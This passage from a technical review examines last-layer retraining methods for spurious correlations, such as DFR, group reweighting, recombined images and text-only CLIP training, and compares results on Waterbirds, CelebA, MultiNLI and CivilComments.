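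SELF did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets, and on MultiNLI, which has three classes, it scored below chance on the worst group. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier robustness to scarce labels. Different settings or a faulty rerun could explain it, and the figures come from the developers of MARLA, a competing method. If they chose EVaLS's settings by worst-class accuracy too, they left out the part of EVaLS that replaces group labels. MARLA gained little from group labels, as choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy added 2.2 points on CelebA and less elsewhere.

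Tuning with only some of the groups known can also lead to poor settings. Gourabathina and colleagues tuned Automatic Feature Reweighting on CivilComments using a single identity, such as Muslim. Its accuracy over all identities was about 38%, ten points below ERM's. On records of patients with acute heart disease, it scored 52.7% without group labels and 87.6% with all of them, while ERM scored 93.3%. Upweighting a network's mistakes can therefore reduce accuracy when those mistakes don't come from a spurious correlation.

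If a group-labelled validation split exists, fitting the last layer to it still gives better results on CelebA, where DFR beat Automatic Feature Reweighting by about six points and SELF by about three. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It trains the feature extractor without group labels, separating examples by how closely their features match the average for their class, and then fits a group-balanced last layer to validation data. It refits the last layer for several saved versions of the extractor and keeps the version that performs best. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments.

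## Whether group balance or unseen data explains the gain

Refitting a network's last layer with balanced classes on a held-out slice of the training split can greatly raise worst-group accuracy, even though the slice is as skewed as the data the network trained on. The gain may come from using examples the feature extractor has not trained on, or from giving rare groups more weight than ordinary training did. Any held-out slice would work if only the first matters, but if balance matters, the slice helps only when the refitting gives its rare examples more weight.

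### Changing the data source and the share of rare examples

LaBonte and colleagues ran an ablation for each explanation. In the one for unseen data, class-balanced retraining on a held-out 5% slice clearly beat reusing the training split on CelebA and CivilComments. The slice and the reused data have the same group proportions, so group balance can't explain the difference. Too little training can't explain it either, because the model was retrained on four times as many examples from the reused data as from the slice, counting repeats.

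A repeat of the comparison between ERM and a 5% slice used a larger pool, made up of the training split and half of the validation split. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments again rose sharply, from 61.4% to 80.8%. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA were within the variation between runs, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 3.6 points.

The test of group balance replaced worst-group examples in a balanced validation set with other examples from the same class. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

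| Worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no retraining | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

In LaBonte and colleagues' detailed results, the first 25% of worst-group examples gave on average 56% of the improvement over ERM. They write that the figure was 67%, but their detailed results reach that average only when 37.5% of the examples are kept. The results also varied widely between datasets. A quarter of the examples gave 95% of the improvement on CivilComments but only 7% on Waterbirds, where the reduced set had fewer than ten worst-group images. On MultiNLI the whole improvement was less than one point.

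All of these sets consisted of unseen data, and their group balance mattered far more on the image datasets than on the text datasets. CivilComments, where unseen data helped most, is a text dataset, so it was among those where the share of worst-group examples mattered least.

### The neural-collapse hypothesis

Hill and colleagues tried to explain why an equally skewed held-out slice would help. Their first idea involved *neural collapse*, in which the features of training examples in a class shrink towards the class average during long training. The average for waterbirds would mostly reflect waterbirds on water, so a last layer fitted to the collapsed features could fail on new waterbirds on land. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a last layer fitted to them might find the boundary that is as far as possible from both classes. Earlier theory links that boundary,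 under certain conditions, to the best worst-group accuracy.

They measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the spread between class averages, $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\bigr).$$

Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. The measure approaches zero as features collapse. In their networks it fell at first and then stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

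The second half of the hypothesis failed too. The distance between a group's closest held-out examples and the boundary poorly predicted accuracy on that group, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The refitted layer also approached the predicted boundary slowly and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.

The collapse measurement appears not to have tested the features that the last layer receives. Hill and colleagues used 100,352 features per image for the ResNet-50, or 2,048 at each of 49 image positions. The last layer receives only the 2,048 averages over those positions, which could collapse even if the larger set did not. The slow approach to the predicted boundary counts against the hypothesis whether or not the averages collapse.

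### Varying the balance in both stages

Their main experiment varied group balance by setting the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0. They set the ratio separately for the data used to train the network and the held-out data used to refit its last layer, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage fixed. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM baseline on the data from both stages combined.

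Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data. When the held-out ratio was lower, retraining reduced worst-group accuracy. A layer refitted at a given ratio performed much like an ERM network trained at that ratio. Averaged over the five held-out ratios, the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retrained networks was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five values was 0.35.

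These correlations are weaker evidence for the balance explanation than they seem. Hill and colleagues list one correlation for each held-out ratio, which suggests that each was computed across networks trained at the five training ratios. If so, a high correlation means that better-balanced training data still helps after retraining, presumably by improving the features. How accuracy changes with the held-out ratio is better evidence.

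Keeping the amount of data fixed also makes the Waterbirds sets very small. The held-out data was 20% of the training split and included about 11 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset can have at most about 44 images. If the total stays at 44, a ratio of 0.05 leaves about one minority image in each class.

The two experiments on CivilComments varied different groups, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier ablation, where balance hardly mattered. LaBonte and colleagues varied toxic comments that mention an identity, the group on which ERM does worst. Hill and colleagues varied the rarer group in each class: toxic comments that mention no identity and neutral comments that mention one.

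### Class balancing and loss weighting as implicit group balancing

Hill and colleagues then returned to the benchmarks' normal group proportions. They trained networks either without class balancing or with one of three kinds (subsetting, upsampling or upweighting), then refitted each network's last layer in the same four ways. On all four datasets, retraining without class balancing in either stage lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within the variation between runs, so fresh examples alone are not enough to improve it.

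Balancing the classes helps because it also changes the group proportions. Retraining with balanced classes usually matched the best class-balanced ERM network, even when it started from a much worse network. For example, an ERM network trained on CelebA with upweighting did very badly, but after its last layer was refitted, it performed as well as a network trained on a class-balanced subset.

This leads Hill and colleagues to doubt that the gains from a held-out slice are a "free lunch", as LaBonte and colleagues called them. LaBonte and colleagues used class-balanced upsampling in their ERM baseline, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features avoids this collapse, so retraining was compared with a weak baseline. The high score on Waterbirds came simply from using the validation split, where the backgrounds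 are balanced.

They explain Automatic Feature Reweighting the same way, since many of the examples it upweights come from minority groups. They also count SELF's selection by disagreement as a substitute for group labels.

Three combinations of balancing methods, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation, even though the held-out data was no better balanced. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter. They also propose that DFR probably sets an upper limit on the performance of retraining methods that don't use group labels. But LaBonte and colleagues found that a version of SELF that selects high-loss examples scored higher than DFR on MultiNLI.

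### Why unseen data still matters

Hill and colleagues compared only held-out sets that were new to the feature extractor. Their experiments show how much balance matters for unseen data, but not whether the same balance would work on data already used to train the extractor.

Kirichenko et al. and Nguyen et al. each compared fresh data with reused data, using the same correction for group imbalance on both. Fresh data did clearly better on most datasets.

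The ablation by LaBonte and colleagues also shows that a weak baseline can't fully explain the gain. If upsampling had damaged only the last layer, refitting that layer on the same training data should have repaired it, but this did no better than ERM on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining on validation data brought large gains on both datasets with class balancing and none without it, so the gains required both unseen data and class balancing.

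A short argument shows why balance may depend on freshness. Suppose the network fits all of its training examples, so that each loss $\ell_i$ is close to zero. For any weights $w_i\ge 0$ that add up to one,

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i\le\max_i\ell_i\approx 0.$$

The old last layer is then almost optimal however the examples are weighted, so giving rare groups more weight changes little. The rare examples have high losses on new data, so their weights matter there. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* gives a similar reason for holding back part of the training split.

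The argument is weaker when a strong penalty stops the last layer from keeping its old weights. This may be why DFR, which uses an $\ell_1$ penalty, improved so much on reused images. The argument also fits CelebA poorly, because the network trained by Nguyen and colleagues misclassified more than half of the blond men in its own training data. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed that the cause is a shift between the features of seen and unseen examples, which doesn't require the network to classify every training example correctly.

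A direct test would refit the last layer on seen and unseen sets of the same size, at several group ratios. In the closest existing experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the extractor's training. They tested only balanced sets, so the experiment can't show how the benefit of unseen data changes with group balance.

### Whether equal groups are best

In Hill and colleagues' experiments, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. The best proportions may therefore be unequal, and Pan and colleagues study this possibility with a simple mathematical model. Each example has a core feature, which depends on its class, and a spurious feature, which depends on its attribute. Each feature follows a normal distribution centred at $\mu_n$ or $-\mu_n$, with covariance $\Sigma_n$. The number

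$$m_n=\mu_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$$

measures how easily feature $n$ separates its two values, with $n=1$ for the core feature and $n=2$ for the spurious one.

Let $\tau$ be the weight that the best linear classifier for the training mix puts on the spurious feature, relative to the core one, and let $b$ be its bias. Code the two classes as $y=\pm1$, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the spurious attribute points to the correct class and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one. The accuracy on a group is then

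$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+s\,\tau m_2+y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When all four groups are equally common, the best classifier ignores the spurious feature, so $\tau$ and $b$ are both zero. With $m_1=m_2=2$, every group then has an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt2)$, or 92.1%.

Pan and colleagues tried 49³ (about 118,000) mixes, and a tenth of them had an average accuracy no more than 0.3 points below that of the balanced mix. Accuracy on the worst group can drop by much more. The table shows solutions to their equations for mixes with two equally common classes and the same strength of correlation in each class.

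| Share of each class with the usual attribute | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 64.5% | 91.8% | 89.7% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 70.9% |

The mix in the middle row is at the 90th percentile, but its worst-group accuracy is 2.4 points below that of the balanced mix. The model also assumes the best possible classifier for each mix, so it leaves out the practical problem that a rare group may have too few examples to learn from.

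Pan and colleagues next trained full networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets. On their own generated version of Waterbirds, the balanced mix averaged 95.3% accuracy over the groups, while the top tenth of the mixes scored between 95.9% and 96.6%. Picking the best of 343 single runs favours lucky ones, but some of the top mixes still scored up to 96.5% when averaged over three runs.

The model can also guide data collection, because its equations give the change in group proportions that should raise average accuracy fastest from any starting mix. This change can differ from a direct move towards equal groups. In all 12 comparisons, following the calculated direction gave higher worst-group accuracy after 15 steps than moving towards balance. In one CelebA comparison, it gave 80.2%, against 69.3% for moving towards balance. The researchers had chosen starting points where the two directions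 differed strongly, so the advantage would probably be smaller from other starting points.

In the experiment most relevant to last-layer retraining, they replaced the reweighting sets of four methods with sets of the same size in the calculated, unequal proportions. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they report that DFR and SELF kept their worst-group accuracy, while Automatic Feature Reweighting and group-robust sample reweighting kept or improved theirs. A reweighting set can therefore contain fewer examples of a scarce group than exact balance requires. But choosing the proportions requires group labels, which SELF and Automatic Feature Reweighting otherwise don't need for fitting.

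An experiment with resampling is harder to interpret. One of the generated Waterbirds training sets had 9,000 images but only 28 in its smallest group. Cutting every group to 28 left 112 images, while sampling in the calculated proportions left 454. Average accuracy over the groups was 90.1% with the larger set and 77.7% with the balanced one, but having four times as many images could explain much of the difference. At least one figure for the balanced subset is also wrong, because its reported worst-group accuracy, 83.7%, is higher than its average over the groups.

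### Learning the weights instead of fixing them

Group-robust sample reweighting learns the proportions from the data. Qiao and colleagues hold out 10% of the training split and train the network on the rest. They then divide the group-labelled validation split into a target set, which guides the weights, and a set for model selection. The held-out 10% needs class labels but no group labels.

They start with equal weights and repeat three steps:

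1. Refit the last layer on the held-out examples with their current weights.
2. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss on each group in the target set.
3. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce the loss, giving priority to groups with high losses.

For the second step, they use an influence function. If $R_g$ is the loss on target group $g$, $\ell_i$ the loss on held-out example $i$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, the effect of changing the weight $w_i$ is

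$$\frac{dR_g}{dw_i}=-\nabla R_g^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

All derivatives are with respect to the last layer's weights. A negative result means giving the example more weight should help the group. Calculating $H^{-1}$ for a whole network would take a great deal of computation, but it is manageable for one layer.

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by mean accuracy, in per cent. The CivilComments results use the version with 16 groups.

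| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR on validation data | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| Learned weights | 92.9 / 94.9 | 87.0 / 90.9 | 78.5 / 79.8 | 71.7 / 85.9 |
| Learned weights, without $H^{-1}$ | 87.5 / 97.7 | 86.3 / 91.5 | 74.7 / 80.6 | 68.9 / 89.1 |

The method improved on DFR's worst-group accuracy by 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments, but lowered mean accuracy on both. On Waterbirds, it used good weights on a skewed slice of 479 images, of which about six would be waterbirds on land, and matched DFR fitted to balanced subsets of 532 validation images. The method still needed the group-labelled validation split to find those weights.

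In the best models, minority groups gained weight, but the groups' total weights were unequal. Weights also varied widely within each group. On Waterbirds, the five images with the highest weights all came from minority groups, and one of them had a background that mixed land and water. When Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the class of some minority images, those images received weights close to zero. Some examples of a group are therefore more useful than others, so group proportions don't fully describe a good reweighting set.

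These results don't prove that unequal weights are better than equal ones, because DFR used different data and a different penalty. Learned weights appear to have only a small advantage on CelebA, where they reached 87.0%, one point more than Qiu and colleagues got by balancing a held-out slice with true group labels.

How much balance matters may depend on the features. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes that the separability of the groups in a model's internal representation predicts how sensitive the model is to group proportions, and reports that this matches results across a range of datasets and models. In Pan and colleagues' model, for example, the strength of the spurious correlation in the training data has no effect on accuracy if the features carry no information about the spurious attribute ($m_2=0$).

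### Tests on other networks

Most of these experiments use ResNet-50 and BERT, but some of the main findings also hold for other networks. Hill and colleagues repeated their Waterbirds and CelebA experiments with Swin-Tiny, an image transformer about the size of a ResNet-50. Retraining again tended to beat ERM only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data.

Pan and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on the mixes that had worked best for ResNet-50 on their version of Waterbirds. Its average accuracy over the groups was between 95.8% and 97.3%, compared with 96.1% for the balanced mix. Their method for choosing which data to add also worked with the Vision Transformer and with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Both of these architectures date from 2020 or 2021, so the tests extend the findings to transformers for images but not to the much larger models of recent years.

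## Groups absent from training: balanced sets made by recombining images

Nearly every reweighting set so far has included real examples of each group. If the training split has no examples of a group, no balancing method can help. Subsetting cuts every other group to zero examples, upsampling has no examples to repeat, and upweighting multiplies an empty sum.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, analyse this case with a simple model. There are two classes and two values of the spurious attribute, but the training data contains only the two groups that follow the correlation. The features of each group have a normal distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ be the difference between the class averages and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ the difference between the averages for the two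 attribute values. The best linear classifier for the training data then has weights

$$\beta\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}}).$$

The two differences always occur together in training, so the classifier uses their sum. Write $c^2=\Delta_{\text{core}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}$ and $s^2=\Delta_{\text{spur}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ for the strengths of the two signals. If the signals are uncorrelated, accuracy on each missing group is

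$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c^2-s^2}{2\sqrt{c^2+s^2}}\right).$$

When the signals are equally strong, accuracy on the missing groups is 50%. With the signal strengths from Pan and colleagues' balanced example, where accuracy was 92.1% on every group, accuracy here is 97.7% on the groups in the training data and 50% on the missing ones. Reweighting the two available groups only moves the decision threshold, which raises accuracy on one missing group and lowers it on the other.

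A validation split from the same source may lack the group too. If one image in 10,000 belongs to the group, a random split of 1,199 images, the size of the Waterbirds validation split, has an 89% chance of containing none. If the data collection method excluded the group, a larger split won't help. This problem tends not to show up in benchmarks, because researchers remove groups from the training split but leave them in the validation and test splits.

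Repairing the last layer therefore requires examples of the missing group and frozen features that distinguish the classes in those examples. Controlled experiments can test the features separately by leaving groups out of the extractor's training data and then including them in the reweighting set.

### What features survive a perfect correlation

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against a grey background, only 1.5 points below a network trained on grey backgrounds. A network trained on the reverse task, recognising backgrounds with the bird as the spurious attribute, scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

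They also found that the network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This helps explain why changing only the last layer can work. But these networks started from ImageNet weights, so the experiment doesn't show that networks learn those features from perfectly correlated data.

Two experiments with simpler images avoid that problem. In ColorMNIST, a small network sorts handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour. Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often a digit had its class's usual colour, then applied DFR using validation images with random colours. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

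| Training images with the usual colour | ERM | DFR on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, ERM scored 94.5%. At a correlation of 100%, 20 of the 25 groups had no training images, yet DFR raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 77.3%. Most of the drop from 94.5% had already occurred at a correlation of 99.5%, when each minority group had only about 13 training images. Removing those images lowered accuracy by another three points.

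Digits are easy to recognise, however, and even features that training has barely shaped may be enough to separate them. The second experiment, on the Dominoes datasets, includes a control for this. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half determines the label, and the top half is the spurious attribute. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights and refitted its last layer on a balanced set.

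When the two halves always matched in training, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of zero on all three datasets. Refitting then gave high accuracy on the digit and clothing pairs but poor accuracy on the vehicles. With a correlation of 99% or 95%, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three.

The control was a network trained only on the top halves, whose last layer was then refitted on whole images. Although its features came only from zeros and ones, it reached 92.5% on the digit pairs, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the vehicles. The network trained on whole images with a perfect correlation did clearly better on the digit pairs, at about 99%, but about the same on the clothing and vehicles.

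High accuracy after refitting is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the core feature. Coats and dresses are easy to separate even with features learned from digits, while 61% accuracy on cars and trucks is not far above chance. The top digit alone can bring the training loss close to zero, so the network probably learned little about the bottom half. Having the halves disagree in just 1% of the training images was enough to change this.

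### Training without examples of the missing group

Park and colleagues tested what a method can achieve when the data it trains on lacks a group. Their version of ColorMNIST has two digit classes and two colours. The training split has 15,249 images of the first class in the first colour and none in the second. It has 3,000 images of the second class in the first colour and 11,751 in the second. A quarter of the class labels are wrong by design, which limits accuracy to about 75%.

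| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.9% | 9.7% |
| Reweighting | 52.1% | 10.0% |
| Resampling | 49.1% | 16.3% |
| Group DRO | 53.6% | 44.1% |
| Embedding regularisation | 65.3% | 59.6% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which adds two terms to group DRO based on the average features of each group. The difference between colours within a class gives a colour direction, and the difference between classes within a colour gives a digit direction. The added terms penalise last-layer weights along the colour direction and reward weights along the digit direction.

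This is possible because only one group is missing. The second class appears in both colours, and the first colour appears with both classes, so the data still provides one example of the colour difference and one of the class difference. If both minority groups were missing, the method couldn't calculate either difference, so it wouldn't work on a dataset like the perfectly correlated Waterbirds.

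Park and colleagues conclude that reweighting the available examples or interpolating between them cannot compensate for a missing group. DFR's 77.3% doesn't contradict this, because Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer to validation images from every group, which supplied the missing one. The two papers' percentages also aren't comparable, because their versions of ColorMNIST have different classes and label noise.

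Park and colleagues also chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a colour-balanced validation set of 10,000 images. Someone with such a set could refit a model's last layer on it. The paper's results are most relevant to people without one, but they would have to choose settings some other way.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

One way to obtain a missing group is to recombine existing images, as Sagawa and colleagues did to make Waterbirds. The 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training split then no longer limit the size of the balanced set. Placing each of the split's 1,113 waterbirds on both backgrounds, and doing the same with an equal number of landbirds, would give 4,452 balanced images instead of 224. These images would still show only 1,113 different waterbirds, and the extractor was already trained on most of them with water backgrounds.

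Recombination requires a known spurious attribute that can be changed without changing the class. For backgrounds, it also requires a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels belonging to the object, and backgrounds without other objects. Deleting the background is not an adequate substitute. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on birds against grey scored 75.2% on ordinary Waterbirds images, compared with 91.9% for one trained on birds with balanced backgrounds.

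They tried recombination on natural photographs using ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, 45,000 training images and 4,050 validation images. A companion dataset, Mixed-Rand, places the objects on random backgrounds. They froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained a new last layer on the original images, Mixed-Rand images, or equal numbers of both.

The layer fitted to original images scored 92% on objects on black backgrounds but 86% on Mixed-Rand, so misleading backgrounds lowered its accuracy somewhat. Fitting to Mixed-Rand images improved accuracy on random backgrounds, black backgrounds and paintings. Fitting to both kinds of image slightly lowered accuracy on the original photographs, because backgrounds are useful there. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, improved slightly, and only with all 45,000 recombined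 images. A vision transformer gave similar results, except that it did not improve on ImageNet-R.

Two further measurements show how much the new layer still depended on the background. The first is how often a prediction stayed the same after the background changed, over seven kinds of background. The second is how often, on Mixed-Rand, the network predicted the background's class instead of the object's.

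| Data for the last layer | Prediction unchanged | Background's class predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 87.5% | 14.8% |
| Mixed-Rand | 92.4% | 11.2% |
| Both | 93.1% | 11.7% |

Refitting on Mixed-Rand reduced predictions of the background's class by about a quarter. (The 14.8% in the first row is slightly more than the 14% error rate implied by that layer's accuracy on Mixed-Rand, so the two measurements may have used somewhat different procedures.)

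The largest gains were all on tests that used cut-out objects, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to the look of cut-outs. The same concern arose with the pasted patches on skin lesions. The gain on ImageNet-R, which has no cut-outs, was small, although Kirichenko and colleagues point out that its images differ from photographs mainly in other ways. The extractor had probably also been trained on many of the source photographs, so the objects may not have been new to it even though the combinations were. The experiment doesn't measure whether this mattered.

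### Replacing texture

Texture can also be a spurious attribute. ImageNet networks tend to classify an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people usually answer "cat". *Shape bias* is the percentage of such decisions that follow the shape. Stylised ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet with the original textures removed by style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. Making it requires no segmentation masks.

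Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the stylised images, alone or with the originals, and compared the resulting model with networks trained entirely on the same data. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Part trained | Training data | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
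| Whole network | original | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Whole network | stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer | stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer | both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

Refitting on stylised images raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the increase from training the whole network on them, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11 points. Refitting on both kinds of image was a better compromise. It raised shape bias to 30.6%, lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.5 points and raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.4. But it gained less than one point on ImageNet-C, while training the whole network on both gained nearly six.

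There were 1.2 million stylised images here, so supply was not the problem. The difference between refitting and full training suggests that the frozen features carried too little usable information about shape. The advantage of refitting is that it takes minutes on a single graphics card.

### Corrective pairs

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use recombined images to train the whole network. They make pairs of images with the same content but different spurious attributes, such as the same bird on water and on land. The network should treat both images alike.

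For each image, they multiply every feature by its last-layer weight for each class, which gives a matrix $R$ of contributions to the class scores. If $R_i$ and $R'_i$ are the matrices for the two images in pair $i$, the main part of the corrective loss is

$$\mathcal L_A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert R_i-R'_i\rVert_F,$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A second term keeps images from different classes apart, since otherwise the network could reduce the loss by treating all images alike.

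Each training step first updates the network to reduce this corrective loss, then updates it to reduce the ordinary classification loss. If the network too often gives different predictions for the two images in a pair, the method shrinks the classification gradient to a fixed fraction of the corrective one. The corrective updates then reduce the network's dependence on the background faster than the classification updates can restore it.

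On Waterbirds without minority images, 124 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3%. It reached 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. When Surner and colleagues applied the classification and alignment losses without rescaling the gradients, accuracy was only 33.1%, so the pairs alone don't explain the improvement.

Waterbirds suits this method unusually well because its test images are also birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the pairs introduce no new kind of artefact. Surner and colleagues also chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the standard validation split, which contains the missing groups. Their comparison methods did not have the background-swapped images. A more useful comparison for choosing a reweighting set would refit only the last layer on the same 248 images, slightly more than the 224 in a balanced subset of the usual training split.

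Accuracy fell as the paired images became less alike. On a coloured-digit dataset with a maximum accuracy of 75%, pairs showing the same digit in two colours gave 72.8%. Pairing each digit with a similar-looking one gave 67.2%, and pairing random examples of the same digit gave 62.6%. ERM scored 16.1%.

This becomes a problem when the attribute is hard to isolate. On CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change a person's gender while keeping the hair colour. The editor sometimes changed the hair, pose or skin tone too, or failed to change the gender. With 1,208 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, but it varied by about eight points between runs and remained below Just Train Twice's 81.1%. CelebA includes blond men, so the experiment tests imperfect pairs rather than a missing group. Luo, Zhao and Liu's SAGE goes further by using diffusion-generated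 images as the reweighting set.

### Text in place of missing images

A classifier trained on written descriptions can also work on images if a model represents both in the same way. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, does so with an image encoder and a text encoder that place matching images and descriptions close together.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, used the language model GPT-4o to write 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenes and water scenes. They joined bird and background descriptions at random in equal proportions to make 10,000 balanced examples. They didn't need to find existing examples of waterbirds on land, and the descriptions they combined determined each example's group label.

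They then kept both encoders fixed and learned a few artificial word vectors to place in front of the class names. For each combination of bird $i$ and background $j$, the text encoder $\Phi_T$ turns the resulting prompt $t_{ij}$ into a vector. At test time, the image encoder $\Phi_I$ does the same for an image $x$, and the predicted bird is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\,\max_j\,\cos\bigl(\Phi_T(t_{ij}),\Phi_I(x)\bigr).$$

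This is close to last-layer retraining, because the prompt vectors act as classification weights on frozen image features. Predicting the background as well as the bird is important, because prompts trained to predict only the bird could match class names in the descriptions, and they transferred less well to images.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with the larger of the two CLIP models that Yang and colleagues tested.

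| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 45.3% | 72.8% |
| Text-only training, main class alone | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| Text-only training, class and attribute | 87.8% | 85.3% |
| DFR with subsetting | 51.9% | 76.3% |
| DFR with upsampling | 65.9% | 83.7% |

The comparison with DFR is doubtful because 51.9% is surprisingly low, given that DFR reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with plain ImageNet features. A more informative test applied the same prompt method to real images from a balanced subset of the Waterbirds training split. With 53 images per group, worst-group accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with text descriptions. The descriptions were therefore about as useful as 200 balanced images.

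Text stood in for images of the missing group during fitting, but the main results still relied on group-labelled validation images to choose settings and a stopping point. CLIP may also have been trained on photographs of waterbirds on land, so the experiment gives little evidence about extractors trained without the group. The method can't be applied directly to a ResNet-50 or BERT without a matching encoder for the other kind of data.

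Yang and colleagues also tested a stricter case on CelebA, which assumed that the spurious attribute was unknown and that no group labels were available for choosing settings. They balanced the descriptions by hair colour and one other attribute, such as age or a big nose. With the smaller CLIP model, worst-group accuracy across groups defined by hair colour and gender averaged 84.1% over five choices of the second attribute, up from 75.9% without further training. Gender itself was one of the five and gave the highest accuracy, 86.7%, while heavy make-up gave the lowest, 80.7%.

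## Diffusion-generated images as the balanced set: the SAGE experiments

Recombining images or descriptions usually requires someone to name the spurious attribute. SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, makes a reweighting set without that knowledge or group labels. It divides the training images of each class into clusters of similar images, which stand in for groups. A diffusion model then generates new images of every cluster by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Luo and colleagues also refitted the last layer of the same ERM networks on real images, so their experiments compare generated and real reweighting sets directly.

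### From clusters to a reweighting set

The first step turns each training image into a feature vector with CLIP's image encoder and rescales the vector to length one. Within each class, Luo and colleagues cluster the vectors by affinity propagation. This algorithm picks some images as exemplars and assigns every other image to one of them. It starts from the similarity between each pair of images,

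$$s(i,k)=-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2,$$

and repeatedly updates two numbers for the pair. One measures how well image $k$ would represent image $i$ compared with other candidates, and the other measures how much support $k$ has from the remaining images. Once the numbers settle, each image joins the exemplar with the highest total. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance. CelebA has too many images to compare every pair, so the researchers cluster 10,000 widely spread images from each class and assign the rest to the nearest exemplar.

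Next, they give each cluster a *token*, an invented word with its own learnable vector, and fine-tune the diffusion model Stable Diffusion v1.5. The prompt for a training image is "a photo of" followed by its class name and its cluster's token. Fine-tuning minimises

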